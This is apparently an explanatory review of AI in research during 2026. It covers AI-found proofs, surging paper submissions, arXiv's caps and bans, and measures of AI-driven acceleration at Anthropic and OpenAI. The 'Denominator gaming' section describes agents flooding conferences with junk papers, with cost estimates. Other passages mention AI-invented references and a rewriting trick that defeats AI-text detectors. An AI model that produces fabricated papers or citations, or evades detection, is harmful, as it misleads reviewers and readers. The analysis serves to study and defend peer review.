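The clearest progress of the year came from work on famous problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had found with his guidance (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, from 1859, says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and it has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody could have read it in that time, but the hypothesis is short, so people could check that the proof was of the right statement.

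In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple conditions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof and simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Many earlier papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, so the refutation advanced knowledge while removing the support for those conclusions.

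The third result settles how fast computers can multiply very large grids of numbers, called matrices. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as a power of n. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. OpenAI proved in November that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Outside researchers had already re-proved the half of the result that gives the faster method.

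These results could have come from the number of attempts or from concentrated effort on one question. Two slightly earlier proofs, for which the companies released more figures, suggest that both mattered. The August result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function involved 600 ideas, sixty agents and about 31 million tokens of mathematical text. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and produced 130 billion output tokens. They proved that a smooth outside force can make a solution break down in finite time. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. An outside estimate put the price for a customer at several million to about ten million dollars.

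These runs made many attempts, all on one question. The Navier–Stokes run produced a 166-page report and a formal proof. Computing for the Purdue swarm cost well under 1% as much at list prices, and the swarm produced ten times as many pages.

A solution to a famous problem also needs less checking. Mathematicians have long agreed that an answer would matter, and everyone in the field would know if someone had already found one. Only correctness is left to establish, and Lean can do most of that. For a new bound in an obscure area of optimisation, someone has to establish importance, novelty and correctness, and the Erdős study suggests that novelty takes longest.

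People contributed to some of these proofs, though it is hard to say how much. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge on guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. In fluids, shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to help extend an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after the company had heard of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. But Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal model found the core of the company's own refutation with no human input.

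Working on many problems at once may also be productive with the strongest models. In September, OpenAI said that its Navier–Stokes model had resolved more than 100 further open problems. That would be impressive at any success rate, but nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how many problems the model attempted. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which collected claims from AI-assisted papers, likewise treats its list as evidence of what people are claiming, not as a count of solved problems.

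### Solving and understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies treat solved problems as a benchmark. They argued that mathematicians want understanding, for which solving problems is only a proxy, and that using it as a benchmark harms both mathematics and mathematicians.

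The idea that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, and not on formal arguments alone, is older than AI. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) cites the mathematician William Thurston, who held this view. For most of history, proof and understanding came together, because nobody could prove a hard theorem without understanding a good deal about it. A model can now produce a proof without providing that understanding. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code may be enough for someone who wants to use the result in another proof, but it offers little to someone who hoped to learn why the zeros line up.

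Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry that results can be announced before they are carefully written up and properly credited, but they do not think that aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful. They argue that anyone with access to the models can now do this, so it will continue whether or not mathematicians approve, and institutions would do better to decide how to adapt. They add that people may read a checked proof to understand it, but its correctness no longer depends on them reading it. OpenAI responded to the wider debate by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to advise on how to assess and communicate new results.

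The medallists do not speak for all mathematicians. Less than two weeks before the declaration, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that mathematicians had no consensus on what they wanted. Daniel Litt, in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, expects that mathematicians with far more powerful AI would be excited and get straight to work, since understanding a proof is as much a part of the job as writing one. In the first round of First Proof, the AI systems together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, but also wrote thousands of pages of what Litt calls garbage.

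Early signs suggest that people can learn from the machine's proofs and build on them. Within weeks of the August result on the zeta function, Youness Lamzouri recovered the same bounds by a different method. Two papers have examined what the Navier–Stokes construction depends on, although neither checks the proof. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared five days after the first, and Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The shorter formal proof is still not an explanation, but people looking for one now have much less to read.

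## More papers, and the burden on reviewers

Volunteer reviewers spend a few hours on an ordinary paper, and the records of preprint servers, journals and conferences show how much more these reviewers now have to read. The records also show which papers reviewers accepted, but not how many are correct. They rarely distinguish between a researcher who asks a chatbot to tidy up some English and one who leaves a whole study to a research agent, so a rise in the number of papers is weak evidence of how much autonomous agents produce.

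### People who write with language models publish more

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues at Cornell University and the University of California, Berkeley, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, was published in *Science* in December 2025.

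The team inferred which authors used language models from the wording of their abstracts, since nobody keeps a list. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 to measure how often people and the model use each word. They then scored later abstracts by how closely the wording resembled the model's. An author counted as an adopter from the first paper that scored above a threshold. The team compared adopters' output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted. They left out core AI research, which was growing fast for other reasons.

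After adoption, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increases were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries posted 23.7% to 46.2% more. The difference suggests that much of the increase comes from help with writing in English. If so, some of the extra papers report sound work that its authors would otherwise have written up later or not at all.

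Kusumegi and colleagues state that they have not established cause. One difficulty is how they date AI adoption. Suppose a researcher wins a grant, hires two people and goes from two papers a year to six. With more abstracts to score, at least one is more likely to cross the detector's threshold. They would then probably date adoption to the start of the busy period, and the extra papers would look like an effect of AI. Early adopters may also differ from other researchers. The detector covers only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used a model, and misses heavily edited text.

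The increase remained when the team tried other detectors and thresholds, so it probably isn't just an artefact of one method, but the busy-period explanation is still possible. The data end before research agents could have written many of the papers, so these figures mostly describe people using a writing assistant.

### Polished prose stops being a signal

Editors with too many manuscripts use shortcuts, and one of them is the quality of the writing. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still works. They measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

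206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

They reversed its sign so that longer sentences and longer words give a higher number. Their rough measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The team found the same reversal in the review scores of all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, and also when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

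This finding has at least two possible explanations. Strong researchers may use a model lightly while weaker ones let it write everything, so the most elaborate text comes from the people with the least to report. Or reviewers may have marked papers down because they sounded like ChatGPT. The study can't separate these explanations because it measures quality by reviewers' decisions. Either way, editors can't use polished writing as a shortcut for judging quality. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says that AI gives articles a sheen but the underlying argument isn't quite there.

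Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely more on an author's name and institution, as readers do in Kuhle's model. That would hurt the researchers who gained most from help with English. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the study's authors, told CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the next step is to find out whether language models can help identify the more rigorous articles. Tests suggest that automated reviewers would need access to code and data to do this well.

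### AI as a research method

A second large study, often cited alongside the first, measures a different kind of AI use. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Nature published the study in January 2026.

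The team trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. It picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Its labels agreed well with those of experts who classified a sample without seeing its answers (an F1 score of 0.875). The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in data. This approach therefore classes a biologist who counts cells with a neural network as an AI user, even if they write every word themselves, but misses one who has ChatGPT draft the paper and doesn't mention it in the abstract.

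Scientists who used AI in this sense published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

Some of this gap could arise even if AI had no effect. The study counts scientists as AI users if they have published at least one AI paper, and those who write more papers have more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, 4% of scientists with five papers would count as AI users, compared with 31% of those with fifty. Laboratories with more money and data may also be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues found that the gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, and took this as a sign that AI itself contributes, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

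The team measured the range of topics with a model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how widely each batch spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. The best explanation they found was that scientists use AI where there is plenty of data to analyse, so AI research pays less attention to questions with little data.

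According to the paper's summary, AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63%, but the comparison behind that figure can't support so broad a claim. It compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total. If the scientists who wrote them would otherwise have worked on a wider range of questions, science has narrowed a little. If the AI papers are additional, science as a whole may cover as many topics as before, or more.

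Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They see this as a sign that groups are working in parallel on popular problems without building on one another's work, and they found evidence of more overlapping research.

Kusumegi and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who write with language models draw on a slightly wider range of sources. These writers were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months more recent and no more famous than before. The two results can both be true, because this one concerns what researchers read rather than what they study. The two studies also cover different tools, and neither looks at research agents separately.

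### Formulaic papers from public health data

Some of the growth in medical publishing comes from papers that require very little AI. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle and takes samples from them, and anyone can download the results. An author can choose one exposure, such as a vitamin, and one disease, run a standard test for an association, and write the paper from a template.

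Suppose authors test 200 exposures against 50 diseases, or 10,000 pairs, and none of the exposures has any effect. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 500 pairs will still show an association by chance. Each could become a paper with real data, a standard method and working code. Rerunning the analysis on the same data would give the same result, so a reviewer would have to know how many other pairs people had tested, or test the association on different people.

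Between 2021 and 2024, the number of papers based on NHANES-style public health databases rose from around 4,000 to 11,500, about 5,000 more than expected from earlier trends. Language models and paper mills probably each account for part of the rise. Language models can write both the analysis code and the text, and paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers. The publication records don't show who or what wrote each paper.

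*AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026) summarises MedPage Today's reporting on how publishers have reacted. Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in one year because they were simple queries of public data. More than 3,000 of them used NHANES. Frontiers now asks that such studies include either a new experiment that supports the finding or further data from the authors' own institution.

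This rule spares editors from having to work out whether AI wrote anything. It also requires evidence that chance associations usually lack. But it excludes careful researchers who have a good question and no laboratory, and public datasets exist partly to help such people. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the website Retraction Watch, blames the pressure to publish and wants medical schools and universities to stop encouraging researchers to publish in bulk.

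### The load on arXiv

A journal can turn papers away for being uninteresting, but arXiv's main purpose is to make research available quickly. Its volunteer moderators don't review papers in depth. They check that each submission is in the right category and looks like original research of interest to the field. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced new limits on arXiv's blog and gave these figures for three Septembers:

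| September | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

In September 2026, arXiv received about 15,600 more submissions than the 24,700 or so it would have received at the earlier growth rate. This excess is a rough measure of what has changed, though AI may not account for all of it. The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

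Boboris says that advanced AI tools are contributing to the increase by speeding up parts of research. The total includes papers by physicists who used a model to debug their code and papers that an agent wrote from start to finish, but arXiv doesn't publish a breakdown. It says that many submissions fall short of its standards. Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, writes that arXiv has seen more thin, narrow papers, more single studies split into several papers, and more dense papers written by AI.

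In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can delay other authors' papers for days or weeks.

arXiv tightened its rules four times in about a year:

- In October 2025 it began to require proof of peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science. Many of the review articles were little more than annotated bibliographies, as The Decoder reported.
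- In January 2026 it stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient for new authors, who now need an endorsement from an established one.
- In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output.
- On 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time.

In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily average rose only from about 1,345 to 1,360. One month isn't enough to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it. Still, a cap on individuals can't do much about growth that comes from many people each submitting one or two papers.

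Prolific groups can also get around the limit easily, because it applies only to the author who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

### Conferences and their reviewers

Conferences need several full reviews for every paper, so growth in submissions burdens them more. ICLR had 7,243 submissions and about 28,000 reviews in 2024, and 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews for 2026. The number of reviews per paper stayed at about 3.9, so ICLR needed about 48,000 more reviews than two years earlier. At two hours each, that is 96,000 more hours of work, or about a year of full-time work for 50 people.

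Later conferences are even bigger. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, note that ICML 2026 had 33,540 active abstracts just after its January deadline, though some authors register an abstract and never submit the paper. AI research has grown quickly for many reasons, including money and jobs, so neither these numbers nor arXiv's can be read as a count of AI-written papers.

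The time that AI saves authors doesn't help reviewers. Researchers in the Google and MIT FutureTech survey reported saving about seven hours a week. If an author uses those hours to write another paper instead of checking the AI's output, someone else has to check it. For example, Salatino and colleagues report that more than 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 together contained hundreds of unchecked references that an AI had made up. The researchers who submitted those papers have so far faced few consequences.

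Some reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. AI may have generated 21% of ICLR's reviews, according to one analysis that Salatino and colleagues cite. That share of the 2026 total would be about 16,000 reviews. The estimate depends on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes, and it may include reviews by people who formed their own opinion and had a model write it up.

A conference gains little from a review that authors could get on their own. Authors can already run their drafts through automated reviewers, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer processed more than 20,000 papers in its first week. Salatino and colleagues argue that this makes it pointless for human reviewers to use such tools in the normal review process. Most conferences also forbid reviewers from uploading submissions to AI tools, because the manuscripts are confidential.

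AI-written reviews could make the load look lighter than it is. A conference that counts reviews would see an average of 3.9 per paper in both years, even if people had properly read fewer of the papers in the second year.

### Denominator gaming

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible attack that uses papers nobody expects to publish. It exploits conferences' habit of accepting about the same share of submissions every year. From 2021 to 2025, NeurIPS accepted 25.5% on average, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. If someone floods such a conference with bad papers, it accepts more papers in total, and most of the extra places go to everyone else.

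Let α be the share that the conference accepts, N_h the number of papers by people and N_a the number that the attacker's agents submit. If reviewers reject all of the agents' papers, the acceptance rate for people's papers becomes

α × (1 + N_a/N_h)

A conference that accepts 25% of submissions will accept 2,500 of 10,000 papers by people. If agents add 2,000 papers that all rank too low to get in, the conference will accept 3,000 of the 12,000, and the acceptance rate for people will rise to 30%. The papers ranked 2,501st to 3,000th will get in without being any better.

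The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every bad paper. If they accept a share a of the agents' papers, the rate for people is α + (α − a) × N_a/N_h, so the benefit shrinks as reviewers make more mistakes:

| Papers from agents | Reviewers accept none of them | Reviewers accept 10% | Reviewers accept 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 40% | 25% |

In the last column the attack no longer helps anyone's real papers, but the conference publishes 500 or 2,500 bad ones.

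Shan and colleagues estimate that a plausible paper costs $2.33 to produce with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and that an agent can submit it for less than a dollar. In their one test of the whole process, an agent registered an account and submitted a paper, which they then withdrew. The test shows that the steps work, but not that thousands of papers would get past a conference's initial checks. They report no case of anyone carrying out the attack.

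Despite the low price, the attacker also has a weaker motive because the benefit is spread over everyone who submits. In the example, 2,000 bad papers would cost up to $6,700 and create 500 extra places. Someone with ten ordinary papers among the 10,000 could expect to gain half a place. An attacker with papers all just below the old threshold would gain much more, but authors can't usually predict their rank that precisely. A large laboratory or a paper mill with hundreds of submissions would also have more to gain.

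The same arithmetic applies when nobody intends harm. If research agents and hurried authors submit many weak papers and the conference keeps its acceptance rate at 25%, its standard falls, even though it looks just as selective to outsiders.

Shan and colleagues' most direct remedy is to fix a range for the number of accepted papers in advance, regardless of how many are submitted. An attacker would then gain nothing by flooding the conference. However, the conference would have to reject some deserving papers in a year with many good ones, and reviewers would still have to read the bad ones. Submission fees would reduce the reading. At a hypothetical $100 a paper, submitting the 2,000 bad papers would cost the attacker $200,000. The conference IJCAI adopted a submission fee for 2026, but fees are hardest on researchers with little funding.

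AI-text detectors are a poor basis for rejecting papers. Shan and colleagues cite a rewriting method that cuts detection rates by more than 98%, and evidence that detectors wrongly flag the work of people who write in a second language. Those people are largely the researchers who had the most to gain from legitimate help.

### Caps, disclosure rules and audits

Avasthi (2026), who has long argued for preprints, makes the main objection to arXiv's cap. The cap makes the amount of science that enters the public record each month depend on how much time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Researchers who work with AI can now move from one question to the next in days, and the cap makes the public record fall behind them. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an author who submits an unusual paper may lose half a month's allowance.

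A cap of 24 submissions a year is enough for most people, but not for a research swarm. The swarm at Purdue produced material for 45 potential papers in a few weeks. Under the cap, its two researchers could post four papers a month between them, so posting all 45 would take about a year. They estimate that each paper needs at least three days of checking, which would allow one person to finish about seven a month. The cap would therefore hold back even authors who took that time to check their work. They could combine several results in one paper or post them elsewhere, but both options make the results harder to find.

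Avasthi also objects that the cap is poorly targeted, and that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should deal with those authors. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled, yet the limit covers every field. It constrains a laboratory with three finished papers, but a paper mill can get around it by rotating its submitters.

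arXiv's defence is that doing nothing also slows science down, because a flood of weak papers delays everyone else's. Boboris presents the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary measure. Its weakness, as Avasthi points out, is that arXiv has set no conditions for lifting the cap.

Honest authors can follow disclosure rules with little effort. arXiv already requires authors to report significant use of generative AI and holds them responsible for everything in the paper. Such statements could eventually help to distinguish the work of people who used AI from the work of autonomous agents. But moderators can't use them to judge whether a result is right, and an author who submits invented data has no reason to be honest about where it came from. The label can also be uninformative when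 the author is honest. Avasthi discloses that Claude organised the blog post from a list of grievances and ideas, and that the draft was then argued over and revised. If the record had only a single box for "used AI", that post would be in the same category as one that nobody had read before publication.

The one-year ban adds a penalty for carelessness. It requires what arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and stray comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The high standard of proof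 protects innocent authors, but it also means that a pipeline can produce worthless papers without risking a ban if it checks its references and removes such comments.

Random audits would be harder to evade, and they would be most likely to catch people who submit a lot. Suppose arXiv examined the data and code behind 5% of submissions and banned anyone who had invented results. An author with one fabricated paper a year would have a 5% chance of being audited, while an author with 24 would have a 71% chance. But 5% of 40,000 monthly submissions is 2,000 audits a month. At three hours each, they would take 6,000 hours, the work of nearly 40 full-time people, which volunteers can't supply.

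Avasthi would have machines do most of this work. Authors would attach the trail that real research leaves, such as raw data, code, protocols and a record of what AI tools did. Software would check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data and whether the methods support the claims. Papers with a good trail would go through quickly, and the others would wait for a closer look. The tests of the two open-source pipelines showed that access to logs and code makes faults easier to find, but an older model with full access still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 32,000 of arXiv's monthly submissions were sound, a checker with that error rate would hold up 9,600 of them. Newer models may do much better. Before letting them delay submissions, arXiv could measure their error rate on papers that moderators have already examined.

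## Output and results inside AI laboratories

arXiv's staff can count the papers they receive each month, but nobody can say how far physics or biology advanced in that time. Companies that build AI have an easier task. Each new model gets test scores and an average prediction error, and anyone with the company's records can compare these with the amount of work behind the model.

### Code volume and research share

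Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures measure the amount of code, regardless of what it does. The company also had a reason to highlight them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as getting AI to build better AI.

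METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, discusses a much lower earlier figure in its research *Notes*. In the second quarter, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as before AI. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter, or the two figures measure different things. One is per contributor and the other per engineer, and they use different baselines.

Lines of code are a weak measure of research. A model may write 200 lines where a person would write 80. Agents also make it easy to add scripts and charts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Code for Anthropic's products may earn money without improving the next model. Some working code also isn't worth keeping. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests.

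In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is closer to measuring research than a line count is, but the raters may share blind spots with the model they are rating. It also doesn't measure the value of the work Claude leads. If people lead 74 projects and Claude adds 26 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude leads 26% of the projects, but people have saved no time.

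### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each actual next token. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In these examples it is 2 and 4, as if the model were choosing among two or four equally likely tokens.

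*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is therefore falling by about 14% a year, up from 2%.

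Loss is a better measure of results than any count of output because a company can't lower it just by writing more code. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Kaplan (2026) notes the same omission in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also includes Anthropic's own falling loss curve.

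*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models improved a great deal through later training. The slope before 2026 therefore understates OpenAI's progress, and comparing a later slope with such a flat one gives a large ratio. The sevenfold figure does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's research as a whole has become seven times faster.

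There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, well before the bend in 2026, so it can't explain the bend by itself, but it could have hidden some earlier improvement if the new tokens were longer and so harder to predict.

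### What made the loss fall faster

The most specific alternative to an explanation based on agents comes from a post on the forum LessWrong. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model around March 2026 that Greg Brockman, the company's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, people had the ideas, and once the company fixed its pretraining problems, it could quickly use computing power that had been available for some time. Two years of delayed gains arriving in one model would make the line steep even if nobody was working any faster. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

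Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026, the month OpenAI's line bends. If OpenAI was in a similar position, agents could hardly have led much of the work behind the first models after the bend, though they may well have written code for it. Agents may have a larger role in later models. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

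Better data is another possible explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using publicly known methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These results predate the bend and may not apply to large models, which can make use of lower-quality text. Even if better data is the explanation, agents could still deserve some credit. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find such improvements simply by training on different data and comparing the results.

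Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes with the published data. Doing so would require a record of the computing power and data used to build each model, and of which changes came from agents.

### Progress at Anthropic

The outcome measure for Anthropic comes from the company itself, which also reported the 45-fold rise. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

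METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain and says other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's own public estimate in August was a little lower. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the company as saying that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report.

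The main alternative explanation is reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models show a similar change a year later, which could be the same one-time gain arriving late. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, also dates an acceleration across the industry to the arrival of reasoning models, though it found no acceleration on one of its four measures. Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate if the late-gain explanation is right, but speed up further if agents are the cause and keep improving.

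### Better experiments instead of more

Choosing better experiments can speed up progress without running more of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models make this choice, using eight AI research tasks on topics such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested proposes each experiment and interprets the result. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs one experiment at a time on a single graphics processor, for up to 40 hours in total.

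Twenty-four experts, with recent experience at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worked under the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed / processor hours the model needed

for the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result, a model with that multiplier would need about 17. With so few tasks the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

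A laboratory could make the same progress by running 2.3 times as many experiments or by choosing them 2.3 times as well, but choosing better would take less than half the computing time and probably produce fewer results to interpret. In one comparison, Opus 4.8 ran about three times as many training runs when it wrote the code itself as when it worked through a separate coder. The extra runs had no measurable benefit, as its multiplier was 0.80 without the separate coder and 0.84 with it.

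The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the best solution they find within 40 hours has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The models are mainly getting faster at reaching good results.

The tasks are also easier than most research in that the model can see a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be confident of the size of the drop. The strongest experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck. They first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs and ignored smaller improvements, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed.

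None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

### What a 45-fold rise in code can mean

| Measure | Type | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code per engineer per day | Output | Over 45 times the 2024 level |
| Research and development led by Claude | Output | From under 1% to 26% in six months |
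| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | Outcome | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | Outcome | 7.1 times the earlier rate |
| Opus 5.5's choice of experiments | Efficiency | 2.3 times the best expert's |

Only the first and third rows allow a fair comparison, since both are rates at the same company over roughly the same period. Anthropic's engineers now write about 24 times as much code for each point of progress on the index. This does not show that 23 of every 24 lines are wasted.

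Code is only one ingredient of research. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses a standard economic model to estimate what the earlier 8-fold rise did for individual researchers. In its simplest form, the model is

research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

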